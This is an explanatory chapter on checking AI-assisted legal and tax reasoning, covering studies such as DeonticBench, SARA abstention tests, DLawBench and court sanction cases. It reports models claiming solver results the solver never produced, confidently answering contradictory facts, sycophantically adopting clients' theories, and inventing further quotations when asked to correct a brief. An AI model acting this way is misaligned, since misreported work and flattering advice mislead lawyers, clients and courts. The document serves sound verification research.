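A program that runs but gives a wrong amount is more dangerous than one that crashes, because a crash alerts the user to the problem. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) found many such wrong answers when models had to translate both the rules and the facts. They examined the hard cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. For tax computations without worked examples, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status, 35% were wrong rules, and 13% were numerical. For questions on state housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from choosing or applying the wrong rule.

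A reviewer can use this pattern to decide what to read first. In a tax program, the list of facts is short and a client can confirm it without knowing Prolog. In a housing case, a lawyer should first compare the coded rule with the statute.

Unwritten assumptions can also affect whether a conclusion follows. In one of the confidentiality agreements in *Know Your Limits*, a clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Strictly, this limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though most readers would probably infer that limit anyway. When the researchers relabelled examples from an existing dataset by this strict standard, 89 conclusions that had counted as supported or contradicted became undecided.

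In another example, the contract said only that a party must return materials on request, but the model's translation added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the contract ends. The solver would apply these invented rules just like the real ones.

The researchers asked each model to classify the formal version of a clause by running the solver, then ran the code themselves to measure how often the models reported results that the solver had not produced. All five models sometimes reported a definite result when the solver left the question undecided. The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding Qwen's invalid programs lowers its rate to 28.6%.

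### Catala and Automated Reasoning checks

Catala is a programming language for translating legislation into code. Its main focus is French tax law, according to COHUBICOL's *Catala*. A programmer places the code for each provision directly below its text, so that a lawyer can compare the two line by line. The language has built-in support for general rules with exceptions. *CUTECat* (2024) explains that Catala's compiler converts the program into common languages such as C or Python, which existing software can use.

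The developers have proved that the central steps of this conversion preserve the program's meaning. The proof starts from the Catala code, so it does not show that the code matches the law. People have to check that by reading the two side by side. While translating an American tax provision and the French family benefits into Catala, the developers also found a bug in an official implementation.

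CUTECat is a testing tool for Catala programs. It runs a program on one set of inputs, records the conditions that determined the path through the code, and then calculates new inputs that lead down a different path. It can therefore reach rare branches that sample tax returns miss. A person still has to determine the right answer for each new case.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate a company's policy document into logical rules, translate a chatbot's answer into the same notation, and use a solver to test the answer against the rules. A passing result is only as reliable as both translations, so the company has to review the extracted rules before relying on them.

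### Vague terms and responsibility for the code

Some legal terms have no exact translation into code. A programmer can write a condition such as "the salary is reasonable", but the solver cannot determine whether it holds, so a person has to enter yes or no. A programmer who instead writes a fixed limit for a reasonable salary has made a rule that the legislature did not adopt. SARA avoids this problem by using statutes chosen and edited to have definite answers.

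A program can still narrow a dispute over a vague term. The reviewer runs it twice, treating the salary as reasonable in one run and unreasonable in the other. If the tax is the same both times, the dispute does not matter. If it differs, the reviewer knows how much money depends on the judgement and can refer that one question to a lawyer. *Know Your Limits* proposes an automatic version, in which the solver finds the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change an undecided result. A lawyer then decides whether to accept them. The researchers have not yet tested it.

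Formal rules based only on the statute's wording would not have predicted the decision in *Gregory v. Helvering*, because the taxpayer's plan met the statutory definition. A programmer could add the economic substance doctrine as a further condition, but a person would still have to judge the taxpayer's purpose.

Every translation also contains choices about what the law means, and someone has to take responsibility for them. If a tax agency published its own program and agreed to be bound by the results, taxpayers could rely on it, and one correction would fix an error for everybody. A private company's program doesn't bind the agency. Even code that follows the official forms perfectly can conflict with the statute, which overrides the forms. The break-even price assumes that the company pays for its program's errors, so a filer should check whether the contract requires this. The filer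 should also record which version of the law the program translates and who checked the translation, because a correct translation of section 67 as it stood in 2024 would give the wrong rule for 2026.

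## Testing the conclusion and deciding when to withhold it

Even a perfect translation of the tax code gives a wrong answer when the client's facts are wrong. A reviewer who has found no fault in any step can still test the answer by asking whether the facts support an answer at all and whether the rule-maker has already rejected the conclusion. An AI system can run some of these tests on its own answer and withhold it if it fails, which is called abstention.

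### Missing and contradictory facts

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested whether models notice missing or contradictory facts. From 91 tax computations in the SARA dataset, they made 78 copies that lacked a number the calculation needs, such as an income, and 108 copies with an added sentence contradicting a stated fact about marriage, filing status or dependents. Each model received the statute and the facts and had to return either a dollar amount or "null", meaning that the facts do not determine the answer.

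In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob had no income, and they filed separately. Under SARA's edited statutes, Alice deducts $7,000 and pays 15% on the first $18,450 of the remaining $32,212 and 28% on the rest, for a tax of $6,621. A damaged copy of the case also includes the contradictory statement that the couple filed jointly. On a joint return, they would deduct $10,000 and pay 15% on the rest, or about $4,382. Someone would have to ask the couple which return they filed, because it can't be calculated. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 for both versions. When the researchers removed Alice's income instead of adding a contradiction, the model returned null.

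The table shows the results for contradictory facts. An answer within 10% of the correct tax counted as right.

| Model | Right on undamaged cases | Withheld an answer | Gave the undamaged case's answer | Flagged the conflict when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
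| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

The last two models answered without reasoning first, and the required format prevented them from working through the arithmetic, which may explain their low accuracy.

The last column comes from a separate call in which the same model receives the same text, judges only whether the facts are sufficient and consistent, and returns the label "none", "missing" or "contradiction". If the label is "contradiction", the software replaces the tax figure with null. With this check, the six systems withheld an answer on 71% to 83% of the contradictory cases. The check also flagged up to 5.5% of the undamaged cases, which lowered accuracy on them by 0 to 5.1 percentage points.

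Sadowski and Chudziak had the software ignore the label "missing" because the models already tended to abstain when they found facts missing while solving a case. The models also applied this label to 80% of the undamaged cases, often with good reason, because SARA's descriptions leave out details such as a taxpayer's age or blindness. When a needed number really was missing, the models almost never reproduced the original answer, but they did not always abstain. Qwen3.7-Plus returned $0 for up to 47% of these cases, which software that uses the output could treat as an actual tax bill.

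Solving the same case three times was a much weaker test. The four accurate models gave conflicting answers to only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases. A model that ignores the inserted sentence once will probably ignore it again, so its answers agree. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, while a contradiction leaves two usable values, and the model picks one. Most of the models ran at a setting that minimises random variation, so repeated solving might find more conflicts at other settings.

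The check worked best on filing status, where the accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts. For dependents they flagged only 30% to 59%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 6%. Some of these misses are defensible. "Alice has a child" and "Alice has no dependents" can both be true, because a child counts as a dependent only if they meet tests of age and support. There were also only 21 such cases.

The study covers one area of law, and its contradictions are stated bluntly in a short description. In a real case, the conflict might be between a pay slip and an email written months apart. But an extra model call is cheap, and it can identify exactly what the reviewer needs to ask the client.

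### Stated confidence

Some systems report a confidence score for an answer. The score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. In early tests these scores were unreliable. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that language models could not always predict their own legal errors and often answered questions whose premises were false.

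In a newer experiment, *Commit or Abstain?*, abstaining was sometimes the right answer. Demir, one of the two PARCEL researchers, used 5,314 questions from the existing CaseHOLD dataset. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and the model has to choose the missing holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 questions, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the correct answer.

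Six language models picked a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. It picked a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct one, and its average confidence in those wrong picks was 91%. Most of the models were cheap and ran on low reasoning settings, so stronger systems may do better.

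GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was too high but still informative. When Demir discarded every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, considerably fewer wrong answers remained. A firm can use such a cut-off if it first finds the right level by testing the model on questions with known answers.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three consumer chatbots to decide 60 cases on Indian contract law and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Ten of the cases concerned a 2018 amendment and related developments. ChatGPT decided 70% of these correctly, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. Across all 60 cases, Meta AI gave 19 wrong verdicts with a confidence of at least 9, Perplexity gave 9 and ChatGPT gave 4.

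Meta AI was clearly overconfident, but ChatGPT's four errors do not show that ChatGPT was too. A system that rated its confidence in every answer at 9 out of 10 and got a tenth of them wrong would be well calibrated. The prompt also told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which discouraged them from expressing doubt. This was a particular problem for the amendment, because Indian courts had not settled how it applies to older contracts.

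Studies outside law give little reason to place more trust in a model's stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, so a firm that switches to a stronger model should measure the new model's calibration.

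### Agreement between answers

A reviewer can also ask the same question many times and see whether the answer changes. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked each of 500 questions 20 times, with the settings as close to deterministic as possible. The questions were based on federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. Each question summarised the facts and both sides' arguments, and the model had to say who should win.

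Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. All three are old models. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent, but it agreed with the court only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement between models was also weak evidence that an answer matched the court's. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with each other 79% of the time, but each agreed with the court only 53% or 54% of the time.

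Changing answers did not necessarily mean bad reasoning. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. In one commercial speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary, and both readings were arguable. Unstable answers can therefore show that a question is open, which a client would want to know.

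### The price of caution

Demir's experiment also shows that a cautious model can abstain even when a correct answer is available. Besides ordinary language models, he tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30% of the questions without a correct one, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the questions that had one.

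Combining two models gave a better balance. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all questions. Demir then accepted its answer only when the decision model pplx-decider agreed, and sent the other questions to a person. This reduced wrong citations to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 1,000 questions, the firm would avoid about 90 wrong citations but do 97 extra reviews. That is worthwhile if a wrong citation costs the firm even slightly more than a review.

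The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and releasing a wrong answer costs k times as much as reviewing a right one. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and withholding it has an expected cost of p. Releasing is therefore cheaper only if

p > k ÷ (k + 1).

If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the system should give an answer only when it is at least 91% likely to be right. GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged that much when it was wrong, so the rule works only with probabilities that have been tested for accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio of these two harms, k, for legal research, and it surely differs between a first draft and an appeal brief.

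### Searching for a rule that forbids the conclusion

A reviewer can look for an omitted rule by searching for the opposite of the conclusion. For the commuting deduction, a search for "commuting expenses not deductible" should lead to the Treasury regulation on commuters' fares. For the employee with a proper home office, the reviewer has to search more broadly for limits on employees' business expenses, which leads to section 67. The reviewer should start from the facts and the conclusion, because the argument's citations point towards the law that supports it.

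The reviewer then has to work out how the rules affect each other. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts, such as when one act repeals another or makes it obsolete. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when given both documents. At least in that test, models had little trouble interpreting a contrary rule once somebody had found it.

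But the models also relied on false documents. The researchers altered the texts, for instance by changing the date an act took effect, and told the models that they could disregard misleading material. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell to 14.0%, well below its accuracy from memory. The larger of two open models from OpenAI scored 13.4%.

A person who had only the altered texts would also make mistakes, since the changes were designed to mislead. More strikingly, the model gave up answers it had previously got right. Outdated copies of real statutes could have a similar effect, so the reviewer should rely on a contrary rule only if it comes from an official, current source.

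### Lists of rejected positions

Some rule-makers publish the arguments they will not accept. The IRS keeps a list of frivolous positions, such as the claims that wages are not income and that paying income tax is voluntary. Filing a return based on one of these positions can lead to a $5,000 penalty. The agency's register of listed transactions serves a similar purpose for more sophisticated schemes, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues took most of the tax shelters in their study from it.

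To use such a list, the reviewer can reduce the argument to one plain sentence about what the taxpayer may do, and compare its meaning, not just its wording, with each entry, because a chatbot can restate an old theory in new language. The reviewer should also compare the steps of the transaction, since most shelters have an ordinary goal, such as claiming a loss, and the IRS objects to how the taxpayer gets there.

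A match with an agency's list is a strong reason to stop, but finding no match is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Agencies list positions that people have already tried, so an argument a model has just invented is unlikely to appear. The list also records the agency's view, and a court may disagree, as the Tax Court did with the IRS in *Walker*.

### Arguing the other side

Models tend to support the view of the person asking, which is called sycophancy. It can be hard to detect in legal advice, because the model may state the law correctly while accepting the client's mistaken account of the dispute.

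*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using 461 Chinese and American court cases. Legal experts wrote two versions of each case, one giving what the client believed and the other what the court found. A language model played the client. The model being tested could interview the client for up to ten turns and then had to write a legal memo, which other models graded against the court's version.

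In one dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But it treated only 10% of the facts correctly and resolved none of the legal issues. The client believed the employer had underpaid wages, and Claude adopted that theory without establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. A reviewer who checked the memo only against the interview would have found nothing wrong.

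Kimi K2.6 made a different mistake with a client who gave short, evasive answers about an online report. It assumed facts that helped the client, treating the report as fabricated and the person in the photo as identifiable. Across the 26 models tested, reluctant and deferential clients got worse advice than cooperative ones, while clients who challenged the model got advice almost as good as cooperative clients did. The best model, GPT-5.5, resolved 54% of the legal issues.

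These scores can reflect ignorance of the law as well as sycophancy, since either can lead a model to adopt a bad theory. A more direct test of sycophancy would give the model the same facts twice, once from each party's side. If the model supports whichever party is asking, its support is not evidence that the party is right.

Asking a model to argue the other side can break the habit, but the result needs checking. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an earlier study in which researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most models wrote the argument anyway. So a model's ability to produce an opposing argument proves little. The reviewer should ask for the specific rule or fact that would defeat the conclusion, and then verify it.

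### Changing one fact

A reviewer often does not know the right answer but does know how it should change when a fact changes. For example, if a taxpayer takes the standard deduction, medical bills do not affect federal income tax. The reviewer can change the bills from zero to $5,000 and run the calculation again, and if the tax changes, there is an error.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) introduced it to tax programs in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*. They worked with tax experts to write 16 relations between pairs of taxpayers, for example that a blind person must not owe more than an otherwise identical sighted person. Their tool generated tens of thousands of random pairs and ran them through OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. The tests revealed several faults, including that the 2020 version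 did not check some of the conditions for the earned income tax credit, a benefit for people on low wages.

Comparing two taxpayers can miss an error that affects everyone. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single person with a taxable income of $20,000. The correct tax is 10% of the first $11,600 and 12% of the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on the full $20,000 gives $2,400, but it still passes the test that more income means more tax.

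The researchers therefore compare rates of change across three incomes. In 2021, a single person's tax rate rose from 12% to 22% at $40,525. Between $35,000 and $40,525, each extra dollar should add 12 cents of tax. Between $35,000 and $48,000, the average should be about 17.8 cents, because part of that income falls in the higher bracket. The faulty program fails because it adds 12 cents per dollar in both ranges.

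Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues had language models write tax programs and repair them whenever a test failed. On the hardest task, retirement payments, the worst of ten programs by GPT-4o mini passed 45% of the final test cases without these tests, 55% with tests that compared two taxpayers, and 69% with tests that compared rates. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts at repair, since the full method used about four times as much text. The models are also old.

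The same idea works for written legal answers, where the changed fact should make no difference to the law. In Demir's study, replacing case names and citations with invented ones lowered ten models' accuracy by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Many answers can change even when accuracy drops this little. Demir describes an earlier test of this kind in which GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, yet 12% of its answers changed. Some presumably went from wrong to right and offset the losses. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) similarly argues that how often the verdict flips is what matters legally.

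The reviewer also needs to repeat the identical question as a baseline, because some models change their answers even when the question stays the same. GPT-4o did so on 43% of the split appeals. A changed name or religion matters only if it flips the verdict more often than this repetition does.

Choosing an irrelevant fact to vary takes legal judgement. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varies details such as the judge's religion, whether the defendant has a private or public lawyer, and whether one judge or a panel hears the case. The judge's religion clearly should make no difference, but a panel could suggest that a case is serious, so a model that responds to it may be drawing a reasonable inference.

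### Sound arguments that fail the tests

All of these tests compare a conclusion with what the reviewer already expects, so they can reject a new argument that is correct. For example, one relation that Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested held that married people who file separate returns cannot get the earned income tax credit. That was true for 2020, but Congress changed the rule for 2021. The old test would then have rejected correct answers. OpenTaxSolver did not exclude these people, which had been an error but became correct without any change to the code.

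The relation being tested can also be wrong. The earned income tax credit grows with wages at the lowest incomes, so a worker who earns more can owe less tax or get a larger refund. A correct program would then fail a test that assumes more income means more tax. Whoever writes such a test should state the tax year and income range for which it holds.

A search for contrary law counts most heavily against arguments that ask a court to change the law, because it will find the rule that the filer is challenging. Federal Rule 11 permits such arguments if they are not frivolous. The filer should cite the contrary rule and explain why it should not apply. The search is still useful in these cases because it separates a deliberate challenge to a rule from a model's failure to notice it.

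Withholding every argument on which models disagree would also go too far. In each of the 500 split appeals, two judges accepted the winning side's case and a third did not. A lawyer who dropped a case because the models' answers varied could have dropped a winning one. When the law is unsettled, the client needs to be told that the result is uncertain and what it depends on. When the facts conflict, as they do for Alice and Bob, the reviewer should withhold the answer until the client resolves the conflict.

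## Putting the checks and human review in order

Software can look up a citation in seconds, while a lawyer may need an hour to read one long decision. A review should therefore start with the quickest checks, because finding a fabricated citation early saves people from analysing an argument built on it. An expert should judge the conclusion last, because earlier corrections can change the argument.

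### A sequence for a law firm

| Step | Who does it | What the file should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the stated facts with the client's documents | The drafter | The client's answers to open questions |
| 2. Look up every citation, search for every quotation, consult a citator | A paralegal with software | The result for each citation, including any that nobody could find |
| 3. Read every authority that carries the argument | A lawyer | The supporting passage next to each claim, with its page and the judge's name |
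| 4. Check each inference and recompute any amount | A lawyer who did not write the draft | The numbered steps, the calculation and the version of the law |
| 5. Search for contrary law and judge the conclusion | A specialist in the field | The strongest contrary rule and the reason it does not apply |
| 6. Sign | The lawyer who did or supervised the review | The date and the exact version checked |

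An argument depends on an authority if its conclusion no longer follows without that authority. The argument about the commuting deduction depends on Revenue Ruling 99-7. The reader still needs to check the other citations against the cited pages, because courts hold the signer responsible for all of them.

A separate model call can help with step 1 by looking for contradictory facts. A model can also help with step 3 by comparing claims with decisions, but the false entailment rate of about 8% in the PARCEL test is too high for it to replace the lawyer. A solo practitioner has to do every step alone, and should read the actual decisions rather than AI summaries of them.

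If anybody changes a passage, the new text goes back to step 2.

A firm can test its records by asking whether it could answer the Sixth Circuit's order in *United States v. Farris* (2026) the same day. The judges suspected AI errors in a lawyer's briefs and ordered him to provide a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority cited. He also had to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they used AI, and how the citations had been checked.

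### Courts and agencies

A court has to check both sides' filings and its own draft order. Staff can run a citation lookup when a brief arrives and ask the party for a copy of anything they cannot find. They should not reject the brief at that point, because the databases have gaps. A law clerk then reads every authority the ruling will rely on, including any that neither side cited, and attaches copies to the draft. The judge decides whether the conclusion is right.

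An agency receives many filings per lawyer, so it should check the facts and arithmetic first. A case officer compares the filing with the agency's own records, recomputes the amount, and checks whether the filing's position is on the agency's list of rejected arguments. Agency lawyers then need to see only cases that involve unsettled law or a large sum. If staff record the reason for each decision, the agency can find other filings with the same error.

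### How many warnings are real

Most warnings from a fairly good checker can be false when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are false, and a checker finds 83% of them, close to the Princeton agent's recall, but also wrongly flags 5% of the good citations. The 5% is an assumption, and the Princeton agent raised false alarms much more often.

- Real errors found: 83% of 20, or about 17
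- False alarms: 5% of 980, or 49
- Total warnings: about 66

Only about a quarter of the warnings are real errors. In general, if a share b of the citations is false, the checker's recall is r and it wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

share of warnings that are real = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)).

| False citations per 1,000 | Good citations wrongly flagged | Real errors among warnings | Share real |
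|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 17 of 66 | 25% |
| 20 | 1% | 17 of 26 | 63% |
| 100 | 5% | 83 of 128 | 65% |

The checker is still useful in the first row. A person who spends ten minutes on each citation could examine the 66 warnings in 11 hours, but would need about 167 hours for all 1,000 citations. However, about three false citations remain among the 934 that the checker passed, and a random sample of 50 passed citations has only about a 15% chance of including one of them. The firm can use the warnings to decide what to read first, but the absence of a warning is a poor reason to skip an important authority.

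### What readers miss in an explanation

People who read the argument also miss errors, especially when they like its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 American online workers one AI-written moral judgement each. Each judgement included an image, a short description of a situation, a step-by-step explanation and a verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable.

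The researchers started with explanations that two people had checked for faults. They left some unchanged and put one error into each of the others by removing a necessary step, making a step contradict an earlier one, or adding an invented detail. They also varied the tone (hedged, neutral or confident). Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system.

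The table shows how many participants reported an error. A verdict counted as right if it matched the label in an existing benchmark.

| Explanation | All | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Participants noticed every kind of error less often when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, more than a quarter of them reported an error in reasoning that had none. Many participants therefore seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. Those who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as for faultless explanations (3.23). Those who reported one rated their trust at 1.99.

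Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the decline may be due to fewer false alarms. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone.

Missing steps were the hardest for people to catch because there was nothing on the page to point to. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Six AI models had the same difficulty, catching 30% to 68% of the missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Even with five attempts per explanation, one model caught only 42% of the missing steps at least once.

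The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many missing steps the checker found. When asked a general question about errors, it found 31%. When the prompt defined all three kinds of error, it found 79%, and false alarms stayed at 20%. When asked specifically about missing premises, it found 90%, but false alarms rose to 50% and it found fewer of the other errors than it did with the definitions. A firm should therefore define the kinds of error for its checker and run any search for omissions as an extra check.

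Park and colleagues did not test lawyers or legal arguments. Every verdict came with an explanation, so the results cannot show whether reading the reasoning makes people better or worse at judging a conclusion. Lawyers would probably catch more contradictions in a brief, but they may be no better at noticing a missing rule, because they have to know that it exists. The researchers also asked participants directly about errors, whereas a partner reading a draft for style has no reminder to look for them.

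One possible remedy, which the study did not test, is to give the reviewer the premises without the conclusion and ask what follows from them.

### Measuring a review with planted errors

A firm can test its reviewers the way it would test a citation checker, by planting errors in copies of old filings. Somebody outside the review team inserts the errors and keeps a list. The errors should include nonexistent cases, altered quotations, misstated holdings, overruled decisions and deleted exceptions. Park and colleagues made one small change at a time and checked that it had introduced only the intended error, and a firm should do the same. The copies should also be clearly marked so that nobody files one by accident.

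The reviewers then work as usual, without knowing which passages are false. The firm calculates the share of planted errors they found (their recall) and counts how many correct passages they flagged. If they find 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If they find 8 of 10, the measured recall is the same, but the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so a small test gives only a rough estimate of recall.

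The firm should calculate recall separately for each kind of error, because a team that finds every nonexistent case but misses every deleted exception could still have a fairly high average recall.

The same test can estimate how many real errors are left:

total real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ recall.

If the reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and also find 12 real ones, the filings probably contained about 15 real errors, and about three remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Real errors are often subtler, so the true number may be higher. The firm should repeat the test when it changes its AI model or review procedure.

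### Three reviews that failed

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, a defence lawyer found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, according to National Law Review (2026).

Three independent rounds that each caught 83% of false citations would together miss only about one in 200. For 14 to get past all three, the lawyer would have had to start with more than 2,800. Either the rounds missed the same errors, or they did not test whether the cases existed.

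The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ordered the lawyer to explain himself, and his response contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he submitted a proposed reply brief that contained one more. In February 2026 Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost the case without a ruling on its defence. She wrote that she did not oppose using AI for research and writing, but that the lawyer had repeatedly refused to verify his filings.

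A law clerk caught invented quotations in a brief that Claude had written for a lawyer in a Louisiana injury case against the retailer Lowe's. The lawyer told Claude about the errors and asked it to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Having the same clerk check the new version before it was filed would probably have prevented this.

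The Illinois failure involved several partners at Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers. A jury had awarded $24 million to two children with lead poisoning who had lived in an apartment owned by the Chicago Housing Authority. The firm asked the court to overturn the verdict and cited an invented case, *Mack v. Anderson*, on the most disputed question about the evidence.

The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) describes how each reviewer relied on someone else. The partner who had used ChatGPT expected other partners to review her draft. The lead partner relied on an appeals specialist and looked mainly for typos and factual mistakes. He told the judge that nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases. An assistant filed documents like this one using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

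The opposing lawyer spent 59.5 hours on the problem and found fourteen places where the motion cited cases for something they did not decide. In one, the motion cited the Illinois Supreme Court as approving a cut in damages that the court had refused to make. In another, it described a reduced award for pain and suffering in a case that never went to trial.

The lead partner called *Mack* "just an extra" and told the judge three times that only one case was at issue. By then he had had 58 days to read the others. The judge struck two sections of the motion and ordered the partner to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500.

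AI may not have caused all of these errors. The firm attributed only two nonexistent cases in its filings to AI and did not explain the misdescribed ones. But reading the decisions would have exposed the errors whether a person or an AI had made them. The lawyer who signed this argument had also dismissed a central case as unnecessary, which is a reason to decide which authorities are important by testing the argument.

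### Errors by courts, government lawyers and consultants

Judges have issued orders with the same faults. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025, two federal judges admitted that staff had used AI on rulings the judges later withdrew or replaced. An intern for Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk for Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity. Both rulings were issued before going through the judges' usual review. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

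A false authority can also end up in a court order when a party drafts the order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because it relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. Before signing a party's proposed order, a judge should therefore have a clerk check it as they would a brief.

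Errors in a judge's order can do more damage than errors in a brief because people must obey the order until a court corrects it. A party may also hesitate to accuse a judge of inventing law.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer filed a brief drafted with AI and received a public reprimand. The brief cited a real appeals court decision, *Dow AgroSciences*, for a ruling about evidence from outside an agency's record. The cited pages had nothing to do with that question, so a citation lookup would not have found the problem.

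In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte repaid the Australian government part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic, not the firm or the department, noticed the errors. Deloitte said they did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but readers could not have used the invented references to check.

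### What rule-makers now require

In *Farris*, the lawyer asked a staff member to upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. He then worked on it for six hours. All the authorities existed, but three quotations were false and the brief misstated two holdings. It claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

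The Sixth Circuit judges wrote that lawyers who use AI must "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation". They held that the court-appointed lawyer should have supervised the AI's work himself or had another lawyer do it, rather than leaving it to "staff". They refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and referred him for possible discipline. A paralegal can run the lookups in step 2, but a lawyer has to take responsibility for the result.

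In *Dec v. Mullin*, the lawyer who cited two nonexistent cases denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from an older brief. The judges found her denial plausible and only admonished her. A firm should therefore also check passages it reuses from its own old filings. The judges added that lawyers can now submit a whole brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis for a citation check. They also addressed the opponent's duty, saying that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

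Greenberg Traurig reads this as a signal rather than a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. The firm contrasts it with a bankruptcy case in which opposing lawyers told a party about its false citations, and the party itself reported them to the court. Handling the problem that way is quicker and cheaper for everybody than a motion for sanctions.

Two rule-makers that wrote new rules in 2026 took different approaches to disclosure:

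| | Florida courts | Australia's Fair Work Commission |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 15 June 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| Must the filer disclose AI use? | No, and local courts may not demand it | Yes, with an explanation of how the filer used it |
| What the filer confirms | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Details are correct and relevant; authorities exist and support the positions attributed to them |
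| Possible consequences | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs | Less weight for the document, costs, dismissal |

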